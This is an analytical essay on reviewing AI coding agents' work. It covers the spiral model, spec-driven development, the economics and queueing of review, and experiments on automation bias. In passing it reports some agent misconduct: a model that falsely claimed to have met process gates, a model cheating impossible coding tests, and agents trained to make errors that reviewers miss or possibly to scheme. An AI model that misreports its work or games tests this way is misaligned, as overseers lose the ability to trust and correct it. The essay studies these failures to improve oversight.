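Nobody read all the code in any of the three cycles, and the most serious mistakes were not in the code. Someone reviewing a finished pull request would probably not have noticed the missing goods or the empty boxes.

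### How far the analogy holds

The spiral's main advantages carry over. The team examines the riskiest parts first, and it can drop a bad idea before spending much on it. With agents, a team can also build something to settle questions that TRW's engineers had to settle with interviews and surveys. The team also loses little by stopping, as when the .NET team dropped its agent's new search strategy.

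AI-generated work moves much faster, however. TRW's first round took two or three months, whereas AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends replacing the usual "sprints" of a few weeks with "bolts" of hours or days. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes an eight-phase method for working with coding agents and applies it to 12 small projects. The median project lasted 3.3 hours, or about 25 minutes per phase. Nobody can gather users, customers and maintainers that often. A sensible adaptation is to let the agent write, test and repair as often as it needs within one cycle, and to bring people together only when there is a major risk to settle or a new commitment to make.

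Costs have shifted too. *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reports on a small project in which one cycle took four hours of an engineer's time, priced at $600, and at most about $5 of computing. Nearly all the cost of such a cycle is the engineer's time. Ten more prototypes would add little to the computing bill but might take days to assess. A prototype is therefore cheap only if people can interpret its result quickly, as the shop's owner could with her list of refusals.

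Boehm put staff shortages at the top of his list of software risks. Agents relieve a shortage of programmers but can make a shortage of reviewers worse. Boehm also allowed each component of a product to have its own spiral, run in parallel with the others. With agents, one person can start a dozen spirals, but the same few colleagues may have to do all the reviews. Decisions piled up in much the same way in Dillard and Ford's simulation of overlapping weapons projects.

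A spiral review is also supposed to commit everyone concerned to the next phase, and an agent cannot make such a commitment. It bears no consequences if it departs from the plan, and in a new session it may not even have the plan. Four times across Moreira's 12 projects, the finished code broke a design decision recorded in an earlier phase. One design assumed that the program would handle its data as a stream, but the program's memory use grew with the size of the input. All four faults were found by luck, one through a timer in an unrelated test. Moreira concludes that a design premise is safe only if some test would fail when the premise stopped being true. The people at a review therefore have to make the commitment themselves, and they need tests to check that the agent follows the plan.

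Finally, the spiral model depends on an honest and competent account of the risks. Moreira's software normally prevents an agent from entering the next phase until it has met certain conditions. The version for GitHub Copilot could not enforce most of them, and the AI model simply reported that it had met them, so Moreira withdrew that version in May 2026. This is one uncontrolled observation by the method's inventor, though it counts against Moreira's own product. Agents appeared more candid in the 12 later projects. In four of them, the software failed to register a passing test run. The agents worked around the fault using real test results and disclosed it each time.

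Omission may be a bigger problem than deliberate misreporting. An agent that has seen only the refund code has no reason to mention that customers might return empty boxes. Boehm had the same worry about inexperienced teams. His remedy, review by experienced people, still applies, but an agent can produce far more plausible detail for them to search through.

### Vibe coding and code-and-fix

Three common ways of working with AI may be look-alikes of the kind Boehm warned against: vibe coding, specification-driven development and routine approval.

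The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term "vibe coding" in February 2025. In the strict sense, someone describes a program in ordinary language, lets a model write and revise it, and judges the result mainly by how it behaves, reading little or none of the code. Many people now use the term more loosely. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) found the term applied to work with anything from no review to structured tests and human checking.

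The strict form closely resembles code-and-fix. The user works in a loop, but nothing in it directs attention to the worst risks, and each repair may make the code harder to change.

In *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025) make a more favourable comparison, likening vibe coding to Rapid Application Development, an established approach that gives up some planning for quick prototypes. They note that people who cannot program can now build prototypes too, but they would limit unreviewed vibe coding to low-risk work, such as throwaway prototypes and personal tools. Boehm could have accepted that limit, because code written only to answer a question needs little review. The problem arises when a prototype goes into service without anyone making a new decision to use it that way.

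Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources published up to September 2026. Most of the comparable sources reported faster work in the short term and higher maintenance costs later, but some reported the opposite, so they rated the evidence for both effects as weak. Reports of prototyping outnumbered reports of production use.

### Specification-driven development and waterfall

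In specification-driven development, people and AI write requirements, a design and a list of tasks before an agent writes the code. GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* contrasts this multi-step refinement with generating code from a single prompt. Kiro, an AWS tool, links each task to numbered requirements. According to Böckeler's *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), a user can run the tasks one at a time and review the changes from each.

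Critics see specification-driven development as a return to the waterfall model. A critic quoted in Conffab's *Your Spec Driven Workflow Is Just Waterfall With Extra Steps* (2025) argues that developers adopted specifications because vibe coding failed on serious work, and that they have walked into "a trap". Marmelab's *Spec-Driven Development* (2025) concedes that specifications keep agents on task and sometimes reveal cases developers would have missed, but objects to "spending 80% of your time reading instead of thinking". The 80% figure is an impression, but the complaint is serious when reviewers' time is the scarce resource.

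Older experiments show why long sequences without human correction are risky. *Empowering Agile-Based Generative Software Development through Human-AI Teamwork* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested six agent systems on building a web program that picks a random student from a list. Each system ran ten times, and none of their best attempts fully worked. One system misread the request and built a tool for generating roll-call code. The paper attributes such failures to the waterfall-like design of many agent systems, in which an early misunderstanding passes into every later stage. In the system it proposes, users clarify the requirements at the start and accept or correct the software at the end. The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents, but a model that programs better can still misunderstand a requirement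 and build the wrong software.

Defenders reply that the documents no longer stay fixed for months. Atomic Object, a software consultancy, says in *Spec-Driven Development Is Not Waterfall* that its specifications change the same day, often within the hour, as new information arrives. It agrees that a team whose specifications change only at the end of a sprint is doing waterfall. Atlassian, which sells a tool for spec-driven development, adds in *spec driven development with rovo dev* that people can review small steps separately and correct the agent along the way. Ge and colleagues also liken planning-driven work to waterfall but consider it more flexible, because an agent can quickly rework the code within an agreed design.

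These replies answer the criticism that specifications are rigid better than the criticism that they require too much reading. A specification that changes every hour gives reviewers more to read. Quick revision also doesn't prevent detail in the wrong places, which was Boehm's main complaint. AWS has seen this problem among its customers, and its *Open-Sourcing Adaptive Workflows for AI-Driven Development Life Cycle (AI-DLC)* lists "one-size-fits-all workflows" as one of three recurring difficulties. Specification-driven work is closer to a spiral when the team writes far more about high-risk parts, such as payments, than about low-risk parts, such as help messages.

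### Routine approval

A project gains little from a review after every cycle if the reviewer approves whatever is submitted. In Boehm's terms, nobody has made a commitment, because nobody has considered whether the next step deserves support.

The case for lighter approval is reasonable. Ge and colleagues argue that when a person defines thorough tests in advance, a passing run can replace much of the line-by-line reading. Approving every small action would also take attention away from the few important decisions. But the argument depends on the quality of the tests. In one of Moreira's projects, 62 tests passed although one safety check could never be triggered. Mutation testing, which means deliberately damaging the code to see whether the tests fail, revealed the gap. The agents came up with this step themselves, as Moreira's method did not require it.

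In another of Moreira's projects, the person in charge accepted the result without running the software, and four defects surfaced afterwards. It was the only one of the 12 projects in which nobody tried the software or judged the test results before approval. One project is not enough to tell how many of these defects a proper trial would have caught.

### Recent proposals and their evidence

Several writers have proposed complete processes for working with agents. Most of these processes resemble the spiral in some respects, but few of the writers credit it. Moreira lists the spiral model among IACDM's sources, for its repeated cycles and risk analysis. Koch and Wellbrock cite Boehm only for a method of estimating costs. The reference list for AI-SDLC, a process from a Swiss university course, does not include him. IBM's account of AWS's method contrasts it with waterfall and Agile, a family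 of methods built around short cycles and frequent feedback. Ge and colleagues describe five styles of vibe coding and match none of them with the spiral.

In **IACDM**, the model first explains the problem back to the user, who corrects its understanding. The model then proposes an architecture, looks for flaws in it from up to 19 angles, such as security and hidden assumptions, and simplifies it. It repeats the last two steps until no critical flaws remain and the design has changed by less than 15% since the previous version, a threshold that Moreira chose by judgement. Coding, testing and a review of lessons follow.

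Moreira considers the method worthwhile when its gates cost less than the errors they might prevent:

total cost of gates < Σ P(error) × S(error)

The right-hand side is Boehm's risk exposure, summed over the possible errors. The inequality overstates the value of the gates because reviewers miss some errors. Each term should be multiplied by 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false acceptance rate for that kind of error. If an error has a 10% chance of occurring and would cost £10,000, the exposure is £1,000, and a £600 gate appears worthwhile. But if the reviewer passes half of such errors, the gate reduces the exposure by only £500.

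The 12-project experiment tested whether the 19 angles of attack duplicate one another. The angles produced 1,100 findings, and each contributed at least one that no other did. This was still true after three further evaluators regrouped the findings without seeing which angle had produced them. The evaluators often disagreed about which findings described the same defect, with pairs scoring between 0.11 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The findings were a model's criticisms of its own designs, not failures seen in use. Moreira ran the projects personally, with a single model and no comparison group, and says that the evidence does not show the method to be effective.

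**Agile V** requires human approval at two points. People first approve the requirements. One agent then writes the code while another writes tests from the requirements alone. A third agent runs the tests, and a person decides whether to release the result. Separating the first two agents helps prevent tests that merely repeat what the code does, but a mistaken requirement would still mislead both, so catching it depends heavily on the first approval.

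Koch and Wellbrock tried the process on a program of about 500 lines for testing electronic devices. The program passed every test in the first cycle. In the second, they changed the design and widened the tests, and the checking agent reported ten faults, six of them major. After repairs, the program passed all 54 tests. Each cycle took six human prompts. The estimated saving of 10 to 50 times is relative to a cost model's prediction for a conventional team. Koch and Wellbrock invented the process and carried out the whole study themselves. Their results show that it can work on a small, well-defined task.

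**AI-DLC** (AI-driven development lifecycle), a method AWS introduced in 2025, has inception, construction and operations phases. The AI drafts plans, asks questions and seeks approval, and the team works through the requirements with it in joint sessions. According to Stryker's IBM article *The AI-DLC*, the team assesses risks at the start and keeps reassessing them, and the AI adapts the workflow to each project. AI-DLC is probably the closest of the five proposals to Boehm's use of risk to shape the process. Adapting the workflow also lets the AI influence how much scrutiny its own work receives, so people need to review the choice of workflow as well as the output.

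The published support for AI-DLC comes mainly from companies with a commercial interest in it. In a talk transcribed by DEV Community, AWS staff said that they had based the method on more than 100 experiments with customers. *AI-DLC Explained*, published by the software vendor Brights, reports that the Indian company Wipro completed a few months of planned work in 20 hours and that Dhan built a share-trading application in 48 hours. Both projects had clear requirements, no old code to accommodate and a team that took part throughout. These are success stories without a comparison group, like the ones that Boehm's supporters brought to their workshop in 2000.

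**Verification-first lifecycles** put the effort into specifications and checks before code. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) draws on 23 earlier studies to propose one with human gates for architecture, security and release, but does not test it. One of the main supports is an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers. AI users finished a task about 31% faster, and other developers later found the resulting code neither harder nor easier to extend. Alenezi takes this as evidence that maintainability depends on the surrounding process, but the experiment, as described, compared code written with and without AI, not different processes.

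AI-SDLC has six phases: bootstrap, specify, design, develop, validate and deploy. Agents can work through a phase without approval for each action, while people keep control by inspecting and changing the documents, tests and code that connect the phases. Martin and Schwander (2026), in *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education*, surveyed students who had used it for a semester project. Thirteen of the 34 students invited completed the survey, most of them with little programming experience.

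All 13 students said the specification phase made them refine the requirements before the AI started coding, and 12 would use the process again. But 11 described using code they did not fully understand because they were tired, short of time or lacked the skills. When asked how they checked the agent's code, five mentioned trying out the program and only three mentioned reading the code. No one skipped a phase, but students often shortened specification and validation, the two phases that matter most for human checking.

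The survey measures opinions and has no comparison group, and beginners had no process of their own to compare this one with. Still, it suggests that people can like a process with many opportunities for review without using them to understand the code. Martin and Schwander now want to add a step for understanding generated code and a shorter route for small changes.

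## How much review is enough, and when reviewers run out of time

The students Martin and Schwander surveyed often shortened the validation phase. That can be a mistake, but it can also be sensible, because some checks are not worth the time they take.

### When one review pays

A review pays if it averts more expected loss than it costs:

P(fault) × P(catch) × loss > cost of the review

Suppose a change has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cost a firm £2,000, and a reviewer would catch the fault 60% of the time. The review saves the firm an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × £2,000, or £120. If it takes 45 minutes of an engineer's time at £60 an hour, it costs £45 and is worth doing.

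If the agent improves and the chance of a fault drops below 3.75%, the same review averts less than the £45 it costs, so the firm saves money by skipping it. A tiny improvement that crosses this threshold can therefore raise the average damage from faults from about £30 per change, with review, to about £75 without it. The firm is no worse off, because it saves the £45, but any customers who bear part of the damage are worse off.

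Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this choice formally in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and use the result unchecked, or check the system's result. They value a check by the same rule, and prove that an arbitrarily small difference in checking skill can move a worker from one option to another, even if the worker is neither careless nor biased.

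The worker's interests also differ from the employer's. In the paper's main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the institution but only 14 to the worker, and the institution counts just 30% of the worker's effort as a cost. In the £2,000 example, if a missed fault would cause the reviewer personally only £200 worth of trouble, the review is worth £12 to her but takes £45 worth of her time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise treats shallow review as rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

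So far each artefact stands alone, but an agent may build on its own earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cost per action when a share *a* of an agent's actions goes unreviewed:

T(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

In a conceptual model, the best amount of review depends on the cost of a review (*c*), the expected harm from an unreviewed action (*h*), and how strongly errors spread (*β*). If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing when *h* is less than *c*. If they do spread, some review can be worthwhile even when *h* is less than *c*, and the best share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), provided that this is between 0 and 1. When *h* is 30% of *c* and *β* is 1.5, that share is 78%, so people would review about a fifth of the actions. Nobody has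 fitted the model to data, and it assumes that a review catches every error.

People need not choose that fifth at random. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes a method that uses a confidence score to choose which outputs people audit. It selects as few as possible while keeping the share of AI errors that go unaudited below a set limit. This guarantees that people examine most of the errors, but they may not notice them. If the limit is 10% and auditors miss 40% of the errors they examine, up to 46% of all errors would still get through.

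### The limit on speed

Amdahl's law, from computer design, states how much faster a job becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *N* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose review is 20% of the work on a change, and an agent does the other 80% ten times faster. The job now takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, a speedup of about 3.6 times. An agent a hundred times faster would raise the speedup to 4.8, and no agent could raise it above five. Keeping the first agent and halving the review time would raise it to 5.6. But if reviewers need twice as long because the code is unfamiliar, the speedup falls to 2.1.

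Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same reasoning to human effort in general. People have to check the agent's work and also settle the decisions where it can't guess what they want. Liang calls the share of such decisions the task's novelty, and argues that while it stays above zero, human effort grows in proportion to the task's size. In simulations with 30% novelty, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the task's size still doubled the effort. The simulations show only what the assumptions of Liang's model imply.

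Liang acknowledges that those assumptions could fail. Tests or formal proofs can check a very large output with almost no extra human effort, though even perfect tests would not determine what the agent should build. One general instruction may settle many details, and an agent that learned during a task would need to ask less and less. Liang thinks this kind of learning is the most likely to prove the model wrong.

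There is some sign of a limit in practice. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autonomous agents increased commits (individual saved changes to a code base) by 180%, but activity at the project level by 50% and releases by only 30%. A bottleneck after coding would produce this pattern, but so would developers saving their work in smaller pieces or releases following a fixed calendar.

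### Waiting for a reviewer

Delays begin well before reviewers run out of hours. Suppose a team has one reviewer with 40 hours a week, and a review takes 45 minutes on average. She can review about 53 changes a week. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average time a piece of work waits before anyone starts on it:

W = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *m*

Here *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time that is occupied, *m* is the average review time, and *v* measures how much review times vary, with *v* = 0 if every review takes equally long. The illustrative figures below use *v* = 1, which describes many short reviews and a few long ones.

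| Changes submitted per week | Share of reviewer's time needed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | 2.25 working hours |
| 50 | 94% | 11.25 working hours |
| 52 | 97.5% | 29.25 working hours |
| 54 or more | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 40 changes a week to 50 increases the work by a quarter but makes the wait five times as long. A reviewer with some idle time can catch up after a run of difficult changes, but one who is busy 94% of the time rarely can. At 60 changes a week, she falls behind by nearly seven each week and has a backlog of about 80 after 12 weeks. *AI Space Physics* (2026) calculates this backlog by adding what arrives, subtracting what reviewers can finish, and setting any negative result to zero.

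The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that the reviewer takes them one at a time in order of arrival, that nobody withdraws a change, and that all 40 hours go to reviewing. If every review took exactly 45 minutes, the waits would halve. But agents' work often arrives in bursts, as when Toub opened nine pull requests on one flight, and bursts lengthen the waits.

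Reviewers may also hurry when the queue is long. If the reviewer cut each review to 35 minutes, she could handle 60 changes a week with an average wait of about four hours. A short queue is therefore poor evidence that a team has enough review capacity. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners were not checking AI output, but they were under similar time pressure.

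Bartolucci and Vivo show that hurrying can be rational. Time spent on one draft delays every other draft in the queue, so a busy reviewer should require stronger signs of trouble before checking a draft. In their example, when risky drafts became more common, the best policy was to raise the threshold for checking from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers following this policy would accept more doubtful drafts without checking them.

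Errors that reviewers miss have to be repaired later, which can lengthen the queue even when AI saves time on average. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a task that takes an hour by hand with an AI-assisted version that takes half an hour to review. In 15% of cases, the reviewer misses an error that later takes more than two hours to fix. AI lowers the average time per task to 51 minutes, but the times vary much more. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the wait falls from about five hours by hand to three with AI, because saving time on each task helps more when a team is nearly overloaded.

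A team that works in cycles can use these calculations to plan the next one. If it has 40 hours available for review, it will have some slack if it commits to 40 changes but will run into trouble if it commits to 53.

### What acceptance proves

Suppose a share *q* of drafts is correct, correct drafts always pass, and faulty ones pass at a rate *f*, the reviewer's false acceptance rate. An accepted draft is then correct with probability

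*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

A reviewer's approval is much weaker evidence that a draft is correct when most drafts are faulty, even if she reviews just as carefully. Suppose she passes every correct draft and 30% of faulty ones (*f* = 0.3). If 60% of drafts are correct (*q* = 0.6), then out of 100 drafts she passes 60 correct ones and 12 faulty ones, so 83% of accepted drafts are correct. If 10% are correct (*q* = 0.1), she passes 10 correct drafts and 27 faulty ones, so only 27% of accepted drafts are correct.

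Having the agent try again until a draft passes does not by itself make the accepted draft more likely to be correct. With *q* at 0.1, each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a correct draft that passes, a 27% chance of producing a faulty one that passes, and a 63% chance of rejection. Each new attempt has the same odds, so the draft that finally passes has a 10 in 37 chance, or about 27%, of being correct. Allowing ten attempts gives the team a 99% chance of getting an accepted draft, but that draft is no more likely to be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the formula sets a ceiling on success however many drafts the agent produces, if the drafts are independent and the system chooses at random among those that pass. An agent that uses the reviewer's comments can do better by fixing its mistakes, or worse by learning which mistakes she misses.

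When tasks vary in difficulty, trying again can lower the share of accepted drafts that are correct. If *q* is 0.6 for half of the tasks and 0.1 for the rest, 64% of the drafts accepted at the first attempt are correct. If the agent keeps trying until every task has an accepted draft, this drops to 55%, because most of the late acceptances are for hard tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same effect in experiments with programs and unit tests, where extra attempts soon brought diminishing and then negative returns once false passes were penalized. *NOVA* (2026) raises a similar concern about scientific discovery. If the false acceptance rate stays fixed while real discoveries get harder to find, false results can enter the accepted body of knowledge faster than true ones.

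A second reviewer helps a lot if her mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If both must approve and each has an *f* of 0.3, only 9% of faulty drafts pass, and the 27% in the hard case rises to 55%. If the second reviewer instead accepts 70% of the faulty drafts that the first accepted, the figure rises only to 35%, and if both always miss the same faults, it doesn't rise at all.

Iyengar measured such overlaps among eight AI judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. Taking a majority vote of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so an accepted answer was hardly more trustworthy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and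 raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points. We can't infer from these results how often human reviewers share blind spots, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

### Mistakes that survive review

A false acceptance rate also depends on what kind of faults the reviewer has to find, and training can change what kind those are. This point is central to the argument about alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, in a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* considers a plan in which AI agents do this research for the next, more capable generation of AI. People and agents then combine the results to estimate how likely the new system is not to be "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals of its own. Bowkis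 and colleagues argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the research agents is trying to deceive anyone.

Part of the research consists of judgements that have no clear test, such as what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one. People get these judgements systematically wrong. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones reviewers miss.

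An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that of 100 drafts, 20 have an obvious fault and 10 have a subtle one. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones, so she finds 19 of the 30 and misses 11. Training then removes all the obvious faults. She now finds one of the remaining 10 and misses nine. The drafts have improved, but her false acceptance rate has risen from 37% to 90%. If the team still believes that she catches 63% of faults, it will estimate from the one she found that she missed fewer than one.

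In this example, fewer faults get through after training than before. The number rises only if training makes obvious faults subtle instead of removing them. If ten of the obvious faults disappear and the other ten become subtle, 18 faulty drafts get through. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether training removes obvious faults or makes them subtle, and the strength of their argument depends heavily on this.

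They give four other reasons to expect trouble. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They may produce so much research that reviewers rush, or rely on arguments that nobody can follow. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose the odds that a system is safe start out even, and ten papers each seem to double them. If the papers are independent, the odds become more than 1,000 to 1, but if all ten rest on the same piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1.

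In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in this one a company might release a dangerous system before anyone found the error. This possibility also shows a limit of the spiral model. The shop owner could not have corrected her refund rule if the first cycle had ended in an irreversible decision.

As evidence, they point out that AI models misbehave more on harder tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding problems, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. They concede that people can easily catch many such errors for now. Iyengar's data bear more directly on their claim. On a set of programming exercises, the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. But these models are old, and the data show what gets past a fixed set of tests rather than a human reviewer. A stronger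 model's remaining errors would also tend to be subtle, however it was trained.

Iyengar found a similar effect with reward models (AI systems that score answers), but the effect disappeared once the pass mark was reset for each model. The safest conclusion is that a false acceptance rate measured on one model's work may not hold for the next model's. The data do not show that training on human approval is the cause.

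*The Verification Horizon* (2026) takes a more favourable view of human experts, describing their review of coding agents as faithful and robust but impossible to scale. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, expert review can also fail to be robust, and hiring more experts with the same blind spots would not fix that.

### Judging the process as well as the output

A year earlier, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* had distinguished evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by considering the reputations of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Most real judgements use both. A manager may be able to catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has hidden on purpose, so it helps to have separate evidence that the employee is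 not hiding any.

Evidence about an AI's process can come from tools that reveal what is happening inside the model, or from studying how its abilities carry over to new tasks. Suppose people can check answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to predict how well it will do on level 3.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because nobody can confirm the prediction without being able to judge level 3. Carlsmith accepts that an AI deliberately misleading people could also spoil this kind of evidence. The essay *Automation collapse* argues that people who judge an AI-written safety method only by experiments still need their own argument that the experiments would expose a failure. If they rely on the AI's argument instead, they have to check it, which may be just as hard.

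Carlsmith's better reply is that AI agents could start with the alignment research that resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics have a good record of exposing mistakes. Much of the field is like this, and agents could use that work to improve the methods for judging the rest. This is persuasive up to a point, but Carlsmith agrees that some conceptual questions can't be checked this way and may stay hard to evaluate. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether better methods will arrive before someone has to make an irreversible decision.

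Some of this can be tested now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can already judge and measuring how much different oversight methods help the non-experts. They also propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find the errors.

### Who pays for checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to a whole economy. In their model, firms can safely automate a task if a machine does it for less than a worker's wage and a person can verify the result for less than the firm's checking budget. When only the first condition holds, firms are tempted to use the output unchecked. The model's cost of verification is

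wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment. It counts towards the cost because the person who approved the work remains accountable for it during that time. Experienced people can judge sooner, but they are not always cheaper. If someone with twice the experience does the check in half the time but earns three times the wage, the check costs 50% more.

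How much a firm will spend on checking depends on how much of the loss it bears. In the earlier example, a £45 review averted £120 of damage. A firm that bears only 30% of the damage would save £36, less than the review costs, so it will skip the review. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit trails, which would give firms a reason to spend more. They warn against relying on AI to check AI, because it makes checking look cheap and plentiful while the checker may miss the same errors as the system it checks.

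Their central claim, that human verification will limit growth, is partly true by definition. Once a check is automated, as with a unit test, they count it as execution, so "verification" always means whatever still needs a person. Their model does not show how much of that work will remain, which is an empirical question. Better tests and proofs could reduce it considerably.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable reviewers to fall, because juniors learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that agents are taking over. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced human work and did not appear where AI mostly assisted people. It will take years to learn whether fewer junior jobs mean fewer expert reviewers,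 since some people may develop the same judgement through the deliberate practice that Catalini and colleagues recommend.

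## Experiments on whether people notice errors in AI output

Reviewers seldom know their false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs they accept. Experimenters can measure it because they know in advance which outputs are wrong. They usually also count the correct outputs that reviewers reject.

Studies of automation bias often measure only how frequently participants who first answer correctly on their own switch to a wrong answer after seeing a machine's advice. This tends to give lower figures than a false acceptance rate, because it leaves out everyone who did not have the right answer to begin with.

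### How many errors people miss

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a proposed value, and marked that value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the wrong values themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

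Participants caught 82% of the values with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the values that broke the task's rules about what to count, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Within one short task, the false acceptance rate therefore ranged from 18% for errors that participants could find by comparing two numbers to 69% for errors that required them to understand a rule.

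The same gap in understanding led people to reject good work. Only 21% of participants accepted one proposed value that was correct. To see that it was correct, they had to know that companies can count the emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

Overall, participants judged about two-thirds of the values correctly. That is a modest score, since rejecting all seven without looking would have scored 57%. They spent an average of about 55 seconds on each table, whether the value was right or wrong.

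*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found much lower rates with the narrower measure. It compared cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on a task in which they identified objects with the help of a guide. Participants made their own identification before they saw any advice. The rate of switching to incorrect AI advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Forming their own answer first may protect people against bad advice, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that it does.

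### Effort, rewards and trust

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a proposed one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer values and missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias.

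The participants with extra work also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to object to anything, and how much harm this does depends on which kind of mistake is more serious. Objecting also takes more effort in code review, where a reviewer can approve a pull request with a click but has to explain an objection.

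Half of the participants could win a bonus of 75 pence, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no clear difference to their accuracy. It may have been too small or too hard to win. Participants may also have been trying already, and made errors because the difficult tables were beyond them or because they had misunderstood the rule.

Participants' attitudes mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct values but were still more accurate overall.

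However, the design favoured the sceptics because four in every seven values were wrong. If only one in fifty had been wrong, the same people might have done more harm by rejecting correct values than good by catching wrong ones. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their better scores.

Participants whose first three values were all wrong treated the remaining seven the same way as participants whose first three were all right. By contrast, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that people bid less to use an AI tool after seeing it fail more often. Each of the 577 participants saw the tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if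 it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

The most likely reason for the difference is feedback. Anthis and colleagues gave participants a summary of how often the tool had failed, whereas Beck's participants had to spot the wrong values themselves, and people cannot lose trust over errors they have not noticed. Even with feedback, bids dropped by only about six cents, although a tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a try and one that works half the time is worth 25.

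Anthis and colleagues had also expected people to lose more trust when the tool failed on easy diagrams, because such failures are more surprising, but they found no significant difference in the bids. This matters for reviewers because an AI's failure on a simple task is some evidence that it may make mistakes where a person would not look.

### Experts and time pressure

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) discusses ten studies that found it. In five of them, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly, answered questions they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others gave experts tasks that matched their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias, and another four studies of that kind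 found none.

The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to check carefully causes much of the bias. This is plausible, although Beck's bonus made no difference. That bonus was only a small chance of winning 75 pence, so the result is weak evidence about how carefully people check when they are responsible for a patient.

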